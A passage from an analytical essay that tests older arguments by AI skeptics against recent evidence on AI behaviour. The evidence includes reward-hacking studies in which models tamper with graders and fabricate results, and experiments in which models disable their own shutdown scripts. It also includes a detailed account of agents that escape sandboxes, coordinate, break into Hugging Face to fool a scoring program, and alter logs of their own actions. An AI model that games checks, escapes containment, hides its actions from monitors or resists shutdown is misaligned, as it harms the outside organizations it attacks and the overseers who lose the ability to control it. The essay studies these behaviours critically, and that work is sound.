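In the ARC experiments, neural networks have also overtaken symbolic search. The best contest program that Moskvichev and colleagues tested had no neural network and searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. In 2023 it matched or beat GPT-4 on all sixteen concepts, averaging about 51% against 19%. By 2025, o3 had reached 77% with fewer guesses. Beger and colleagues also tested whether o3 did better when it could run programs. When it received the puzzles as text, programs made almost no difference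 (76% with them, 77% without). When it received them as pictures, programs raised its score from 6% to 29% because it could use them to read the grid. In that experiment, the programs made up for o3's trouble reading the images rather than for poor reasoning.

The dispute over whether o3 is a hybrid is partly about what the word means. Someone could call o3 a hybrid because it reasons in written steps, and words are symbols. But by that definition GPT-2 was also a hybrid, and Marcus used GPT-2 as his example of what was wrong with deep learning. The dispute matters for safety because Marcus and Davis wanted a system whose rules engineers could read and change. Astra's notes are readable, but its hidden reasoning is not, and it got its best score with the set-up that preserved that reasoning.

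### AI that helps to build AI

Pinker saw "no signs of foom" in 2018, but AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. The company used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution. In October, thezvi reported in the newsletter *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still rising exponentially.

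OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

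The evidence for a runaway loop is weaker. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI ability. Since April 2024, the best score on it has risen at a fairly steady rate of around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. If AI's growing share of the work were already producing such a loop, the index should have kept accelerating, unless its scale hides the acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam, whose chip factory example Pinker borrowed, looked for signs of acceleration and judged that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat.

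Research also involves more than writing code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that agents are worse at judging what is worth concluding than at programming. Progress between models is also uneven. In *AI #197*, published in December, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

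AI can do a large share of research without making it much faster. If AI did a fraction *s* of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Anthropic's 26%, if it were a share of time, would make research about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would be twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. The steady progress of 2026 is therefore what one would expect at 26%, and it is little evidence of what would happen at 90%.

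## Evidence on goals: whether a system that understands an instruction follows it

Pinker, Mitchell, and Marcus and Davis all expected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant and so avoid absurd harm. Researchers can test this with language models by examining separately whether the models understand what people intend and, if so, whether they act on it.

### Grasping what people mean

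Some evidence on the first question comes from ordinary programming work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which programmers used coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. They found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. In about 27% of these, the agent had misread what the programmer wanted, which is roughly one misreading for every five sessions.

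Most of the misreadings were reasonable. In 44% of them, the programmer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. One agent, asked to divide a long list into pages, built a list that kept loading as the reader scrolled, but the programmer had wanted separate pages to click through. A human contractor could have made the same mistake, which is nothing like Pinker's robot and the waiter. The true number of misreadings is higher, because the count leaves out those that programmers corrected without comment. The count still suggests that agents usually understand what people want.

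Developers did not achieve this by writing down what people want. They train a typical model in roughly four steps:

1. The network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Much of this writing shows people asking for things and others responding, so the network predicts better if it picks up what such requests usually mean.
2. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses.
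3. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers adjust the network to produce more answers of the kind people chose. An answer that obeys the words but misses the point will usually lose.
4. Developers then give the network tasks that a program can check automatically, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and reinforce whatever passes.

The first three steps favor a model that understands people, but the fourth rewards it for scoring well, whether or not the score matches what anyone wanted. Scores based on taste can also reward the wrong behavior. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview for MIRI, retells OpenAI's account of an attempt to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The scoring system happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and several versions of the model came to mention them excessively.

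Older stories about literal-minded machines, such as the household robot that cooked the cat, now look dated. A chatbot asked for a high-protein dinner without meat will suggest eggs or lentils, because it has learned many things that its user didn't say. Davis's view that machines would find ordinary human ethics fairly easy to understand has held up well.

This counts against the cartoon examples but not against the whole case they illustrated. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a machine that understands its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about goals that training produces by accident, which a machine could have no matter how well it understands instructions.

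### Cheating on purpose

Specification gaming continued after models began to understand their tasks. METR gives models difficult programming and research problems and scores the results. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by tampering with the scoring or by using answers they were not meant to see. METR calls both reward hacking, though the models received no reward during its tests.

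Most of the examples came from OpenAI's o3. METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, including all 21 runs on one of those problems. On HCAST, a larger set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). The model could see exactly how RE-Bench was scored, which made cheating easier and may also have prompted it.

In one problem, o3 had to write a very fast program to do a calculation. It returned the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and tampered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Unlike the boat that went in circles in *Coast Runners*, which had no concept of a race, o3 could state what the user wanted but had done something else.

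METR also tried adding a sentence or two to the instructions for the problem on which o3 always cheated.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. But if understanding an instruction were enough to make a system follow it, "do not cheat" should have brought the rate of cheating close to zero.

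Some of this behavior may come from misunderstanding the rules rather than ignoring them. On certain tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted. It may have treated the tests as puzzles that included finding a loophole, and the story about Alzheimer's disease may not have been convincing. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes came with a written rationale. Based on this result, Thaman suggested that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

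A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers used extra training to give o3 assumptions about what its users wanted and what the grading program would reward, then looked at cases where these conflicted. The model strongly favored what the grader would reward, increasingly so as its training progressed.

### Customer ratings and sales quotas

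Models also cheat outside programming tests, which are unusual because a machine marks them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from several companies in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one of these five, the model handled customer complaints and had to send each customer a link for rating the service. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model left out the link more often when the customer was angry. In another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

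They also compared four pairs of models in which developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in the fourth step above, to produce the second. In every pair, the second model gamed more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which fits this training's heavy use of mathematics and code. Part of the rise may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

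Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit a particular loophole in the task substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. METR had found that instructions against gaming had almost no effect on o3. METR's instructions were mostly general, which could explain some of the difference. Specific instructions are little help to a user who doesn't know where the loopholes are.

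Tang and colleagues found something similar in real use. The most common complaint, at 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke a rule the programmer had stated, ahead of misreading the programmer's intention. Agents kept asking for confirmation after programmers had told them to stop, and one turned a small change to a database column into a full overhaul. These failures are harder to interpret than o3's cheating, because an agent may have lost track of a rule over a long conversation rather than understood it and ignored it.

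### Do abler systems cheat more?

Shane's stories suggested that a better program could be worse at doing what people wanted, but they were anecdotes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different sizes in four simulated worlds. They gave the agents nine slightly wrong objectives and separately measured how well the agents achieved the true goal.

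In one world, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was mainly to shorten everyone's journey, but the agent's score was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars are driving on the highway at 60 miles an hour and must slow to 50 to let one car in.

- If the car merges, all eleven drive at 50, and the average is 50.
- If the car stops on the ramp, ten drive at 60 and one at 0, and the average is 600/11, or about 54.5.

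Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, but larger ones learned to score better by stopping it, which left its passengers stuck. Five of the nine objectives led to failures of this kind as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five, performance on the true goal fell suddenly once the agents passed some level of ability. Tests on slightly weaker agents would have given little warning. In an Atari game, however, more capable agents also did better on the true goal, because the skills that earned points under the wrong objective also helped under the right one. None of these agents understood language, so the experiment tests the effects of greater ability, not whether a system would ignore an intention it understood.

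The evidence on language models is mixed, even as reported by Rogero, who works for an institute that has long warned about AI. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, the same pattern held except for Anthropic's Claude models, and on a third, more capable models cheated less. Thaman found that some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder ones, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect easy tests.

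In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a 50% time horizon for it.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
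| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

Cheating on this scale gives the skeptics a reason to doubt the systems' ability, since some high scores may not reflect the skill they seem to measure. Rogero reports that when Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

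### From cheating to sabotage

In a late 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack, or cheat on tests, during training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behavior that the training had not aimed at, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested the model only by chatting with it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

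When developers told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, learning to exploit it led to much less misbehavior of other kinds. Rogero thinks this is because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training does not reinforce disobedience. He adds that nobody understands well why the method works and that it has known gaps.

The finding complicates both camps' arguments. It suggests that bad behavior can spread from one kind of task to another, so a small fault in a reward may have larger effects than its designers expect. It also suggests that engineers can limit the damage without first writing a perfect objective.

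### The case that engineers will fix it

Pinker would answer that these are faults in training and that companies will correct them, as they corrected faults in cars, because customers don't want software that fakes its results. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of complaints fell over time, but a growing share of them were about agents breaking rules or reporting inaccurately on their own work. About 90% of the episodes made extra work for programmers and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That figure is approximate because a language model labeled the episodes, and its severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

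Serious misconduct also seems to be rare in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that searched real coding sessions for agents misrepresenting their success or weakening the checks on their work. It found severe cases of each in nearly 2% of sessions. How reassuring this is depends on what the agents do and how many are running. At that rate, a million sessions would include nearly 20,000 with severe cases of each kind.

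*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides better evidence that such faults can be reduced. In this study from Anthropic and its fellows program, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days.

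The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results of the tests for one failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 0.33, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

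The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than the methods that 28 experienced safety researchers proposed for seven of the failures. That comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The reductions were only partial. On flattery, for instance, two runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The main experiments used small models, but Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that model's score on a behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been using the same audit to choose between its methods, which probably inflated the score.

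The agents sometimes cheated too. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a step that the rules banned. None of the flagged methods were among those the study reported, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

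Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw gaming increase during reinforcement learning. The agents used by Chen and colleagues also needed tests that already measured the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research has no such tests, and that automated work on it could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor machines notice.

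Penalizing every instance of cheating that developers catch can also teach a model to cheat less visibly. METR recommends fixing the loophole instead. It found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because the misconduct suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. A model that has stopped cheating and one that has learned to hide it can look the same from outside, and METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

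### Knowing and caring

The skeptics were right that capable systems generally understand what people mean, and the mistakes these systems make are mostly the kind a person might make. Pinker was wrong to treat this understanding as a guarantee of good behavior.

Marcus and Davis's cautious claim, that a machine with common sense could apply a general rule people gave it, holds up better. o3 could apply the rule against cheating, since it recognized its own violation. But there was no reliable way to make it obey, and Marcus and Davis never thought deep learning would provide one. Mitchell could object that these models have not grown up in human society and lack the integrated intelligence she had in mind, so her theory is still open. But a machine can evidently absorb a lot of human talk about values without always acting on it.

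Understanding an instruction does make a difference to whether a system follows it. METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of o3's runs on HCAST, and models often follow instructions that no engineer anticipated. Models seem most prone to disregard instructions they understand where training has rewarded a score that doesn't match what people want. This is close to Russell's account of misalignment, except that the machine can now explain that mismatch.

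None of this shows that a model has a lasting goal of its own, which Bostrom's argument requires. A habit of chasing scores might end with each task. Cheating on a programming test also does little harm, and METR wrote in 2025 that situations in which it would cause substantial harm were "rather contrived". They seem less contrived since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. In its report on Sol, METR says that limited ability does more than good goals to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models, and it expects goals to matter more as ability grows.

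## Evidence on engineering: testing, off switches and the choice not to build

Pinker and Davis expected safety to depend on more than a machine's goals. They also trusted engineers to test a machine before using it, switch it off if it misbehaved, and leave the most dangerous machines unbuilt. Pinker thought engineers would have few such projects to refuse, because as far as he knew nobody was trying to build a general intelligence.

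### The projects Pinker had not heard of

When Pinker wrote that there were no projects to build an AGI, DeepMind's stated mission was already to "solve intelligence". In April 2018, two months after *Enlightenment Now* came out, OpenAI said in its new charter that it would try to build AGI directly. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, this definition doesn't require the single scale of intelligence that Pinker objected to. Pinker could not have read the charter before he finished his book, but DeepMind had been open about its aim for years, and Torres counted dozens of smaller projects.

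The aim has not changed since. OpenAI still gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). President Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The new term presumably also covers the chatbot he ordered for a government website the same day, and its use is not evidence that anyone has built what Bostrom defined.

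In his 2020 conversation with Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker made the narrower claim that money was pouring into AI, but not into "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer and with the power to kidnap people". This is still true. Companies want general systems that many customers will pay for, and none has announced a machine with a single goal and control of everything. But he was wrong about AGI itself, so the companies that would have to follow his advice not to build dangerous machines are already trying to build very capable ones.

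### The break-in at Hugging Face

Pinker wrote in Popular Science that AI is "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". The July 2026 accident, however, happened during a test.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, although OpenAI's product GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

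During training in May, agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that stored software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet. In July, agents that were stuck on their ExploitGym tasks set up a message board there and shared what they found. Some got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. Then they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

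OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study a week of this activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned in six days at the company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their main findings, including that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

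They had already worked out how to produce a flag for any task without solving it, so they were not looking for the test's answers. But some had read online that the test's scoring program also checked how an agent got its flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI later found that its own version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

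The test's difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that drove the attack also had an unusually large reasoning budget, and as they used more of it, some tried riskier methods. OpenAI now trains its models to say that a task is broken, or to stop.

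One agent wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another objected that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An engineer who saw that objection and concluded that the second agent would behave would have been wrong within minutes.

The damage was limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

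### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. This table combines its own account with those of Axios and Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged activity that staff traced to the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
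| July 4 | Heavy use by agents knocked out the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party's AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on July 20 found that its agents were responsible |

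Hugging Face therefore detected the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to the police before its announcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Other companies had similar accidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The company disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters). Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests (Axios). On September 20 another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration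 error. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

### Did testing work?

Pinker could find much support in this record. The research model that led the attack never reached a customer. OpenAI investigated, published what went wrong and changed its methods, much as engineers do after a plane crash. Pinker likes to point out that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, and OpenAI already had protections that would probably have prevented the attack, but it had not used them. When the company reran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written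 reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

But it had left off some of the protections because the test was meant to find out the most a model could do, and safeguards would have hidden some of that. Testing a food processor without its guard endangers only the tester, but an agent that can break into computers is a risk to anyone whose computer it can reach, so its test is only as safe as the sandbox. In such cases testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Pinker's picture of engineers who test a machine before giving it power doesn't fit these cases, because the test already gives the agent some power.

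Hugging Face's security team, rather than the test, caught the problem. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, not to show whether agents would leave their sandboxes, and the people running it didn't notice when they did. OpenAI's security alert came three days after Hugging Face went public. The fault had also appeared earlier, in training, where OpenAI sometimes rewarded agents that reached an answer by tampering with their surroundings. This may have taught the research model to do it more.

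After the September incident, OpenAI tried a better kind of test, in which teams of agents tried to break out of their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and the company repaired these before it resumed training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which is a fairly modest assurance. In October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

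This is close to Pinker's gradual engineering, which depends on failures that people notice and survive. The July failure met both conditions. Investigators could reconstruct it because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and reasoned in readable text, even though some tried to alter the records of their actions. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Russell's older worry that no test can cover everything a machine might do in the world also applies to sandboxes, because their designers have to anticipate every way out.

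### Knowing when to press the switch

Davis proposed putting an off switch out of the machine's reach, which he thought was "very easily done". Experiments have tested a weaker arrangement, in which the shutdown script is software that the model can edit. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI, reported that several language models had sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models also had a task to finish, and that the behavior disappeared when they told the models clearly that shutdown took priority.

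The July incident is a better test of his view and supports it on the narrow point, since OpenAI's account mentions no resistance when staff began stopping the runs. Deciding to stop them was harder. On June 27 the people on call looked at the evidence and let the evaluation continue, and during the attack nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it, which depends on records and alarms. The agents had put much of their effort into altering the logs of their own actions, and the secrets they could read at OpenAI included credentials from a security monitoring tool.

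Stopping a run also doesn't undo what it has done. When staff rebuilt the package service in early July, they erased the message board, but agents had a new one by July 8. On July 19, in a separate test, a different model found a digital key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access. Davis was thinking of a robot, which is in one place and does nothing once the power is off. The July agents were hundreds of separate runs on shared computers, and other agents could use what they left behind.

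At OpenAI, somebody used to have to make the case for stopping a test. The company has since changed its rules, and for the most severe alerts, the people on duty must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases automatically.

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Davis acknowledged that turning off a machine may do great damage if, for example, it runs the power grid. The cases so far are different, because stopping a company's test harms few people outside the company. His 2014 review also warned that "some foolish or malicious person" might build a superintelligence with control of its own off switch. Nobody at OpenAI intended to give agents that kind of control, but on July 19 agents gained administrator access to a cluster of computers that supported the company's sandboxes. People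 could still shut everything down. OpenAI also expects that models anyone can download will soon be about as capable as its own. Only the person running such a model on a private computer can turn it off.

### Pauses and promises

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer was "Don't build one." *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to his chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people might build such a system unintentionally. This objection describes what happened at OpenAI quite well, although the system there was nothing like a Doomsday Computer. No one decided to build a swarm of agents that would attack another company. OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and it thinks this training led agents without any tools for teamwork to begin communicating. A company can follow Pinker's advice only if it can tell, before or during training,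 that it is building something it shouldn't.

OpenAI held back once the danger was visible. For two weeks in August it paused part of the training of models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After the September incident it stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. This is the best single piece of evidence for Pinker's view in the record, because a company tested a valuable product, found a fault that mattered and didn't sell it.

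The pauses were short, though, and OpenAI made each of these decisions alone. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after the hold on its largest run ended, and by December the blogger thezvi was reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These decisions show that a leading company will give up some weeks of progress for safety, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if the repair needed two years and a rival was about to overtake it.

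Anthropic had answered a similar question in February 2026. In its earlier safety policy, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is easy to follow, since a careful company that stops by itself may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But if three companies of about equal strength all adopted this rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

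Anthropic no longer promises to pause dangerous work in every case, but it still pauses some. In August it halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

An agreement among all the companies could remove their fear of being overtaken. On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for internal controls on each company's models, a team to check that they work, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal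 force, no penalties and no supervising agency. None of the four measures requires a company to stop training or withhold a model.

In 2014 Davis said he would accept stricter limits, like the Asilomar guidelines that biologists drew up in 1975 for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Many of the biologists had voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments until there were rules. AI companies have not agreed to anything similar, and the rivalry with China that Lee described gives governments a reason not to require it.

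On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

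Pinker argued in 2019 that people who predict technological disaster forget about laws and institutions. Legal institutions have begun to respond too. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena about the July attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies and a new government task force that is considering how existing liability law could apply to them. If a company has to pay for what its agents break, careful testing becomes cheaper than careless testing, even in a close race. Liability would help most with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim survives and can sue.

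## What the authors have said since ChatGPT

Gary Marcus was asking for laws on AI more than three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he joined Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. One risk listed in the letter was that machines might eventually outsmart and replace people. This was closer to Russell's worry than to that of Marcus, who still thought language models had little to do with superintelligence.

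### Why Marcus wanted laws without expecting AGI

Marcus answered the obvious question in a post the same month called "AI risk ≠ AGI risk". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models are unreliable, and they state falsehoods as fluently as facts.
2. Companies are giving them to millions of people and connecting them to other software.
3. Criminals and propagandists can use them cheaply, and don't mind if some of the output is wrong.
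4. So they can do serious harm at their present level of ability, whether or not AGI is near.

This fits what Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in 2019, that developers should either change their approach or greatly restrict what deep learning systems may do. The companies kept deep learning and gave it more to do, so by Marcus's reasoning the case for restrictions became stronger.

Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marcus proposed an international agency for AI and a safety review, similar to the one for new drugs, before companies release a system widely. Altman also asked for regulation (PBS News Hour, *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed*). Marcus's 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, argues for stronger privacy rights, legal liability for AI companies and independent oversight. Hoffmann's *'Not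 on the Best Path'* quotes Marcus as saying that "we are not on the best path right now, either technically or morally."

By December 2025 Marcus was also giving a technical reason. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told an audience "you can't really align" large language models, because they lack knowledge of the world. He thought AGI might one day bring the revolution that developers had promised from language models. So he objects to the present technology and how companies use it, but not to general intelligence as a goal.

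### Marcus on the progress of 2025 and 2026

Marcus has changed his views on AI's abilities less than his views on policy. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that larger networks and more data would be enough for AGI, and that the idea had failed. That October, he told the Royal Society in London that investment in it had reached a trillion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his complaint that Altman treats scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more data and computing power, as laws of nature. Marcus compared them to Moore's Law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then weakened.

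In 2025, he and Davis criticized METR's graph of time horizons. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praised most of the technical report but thought METR claimed far more in its blog and tweets than the study supported. They also objected to people who extended the line on the graph to predict that within a year AI would handle most messy intellectual tasks that take over an hour.

The graph caused a bigger stir in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "a real advance" and agreed that Mythos was very good at programming. But he made several objections to the panic:

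- Success half the time is a low bar, and reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI.
- The tasks are all in software. The graph doesn't show that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.
- Software engineers may oversee projects for months or years, and the graph covers jobs of a day or two.
- Much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger networks.

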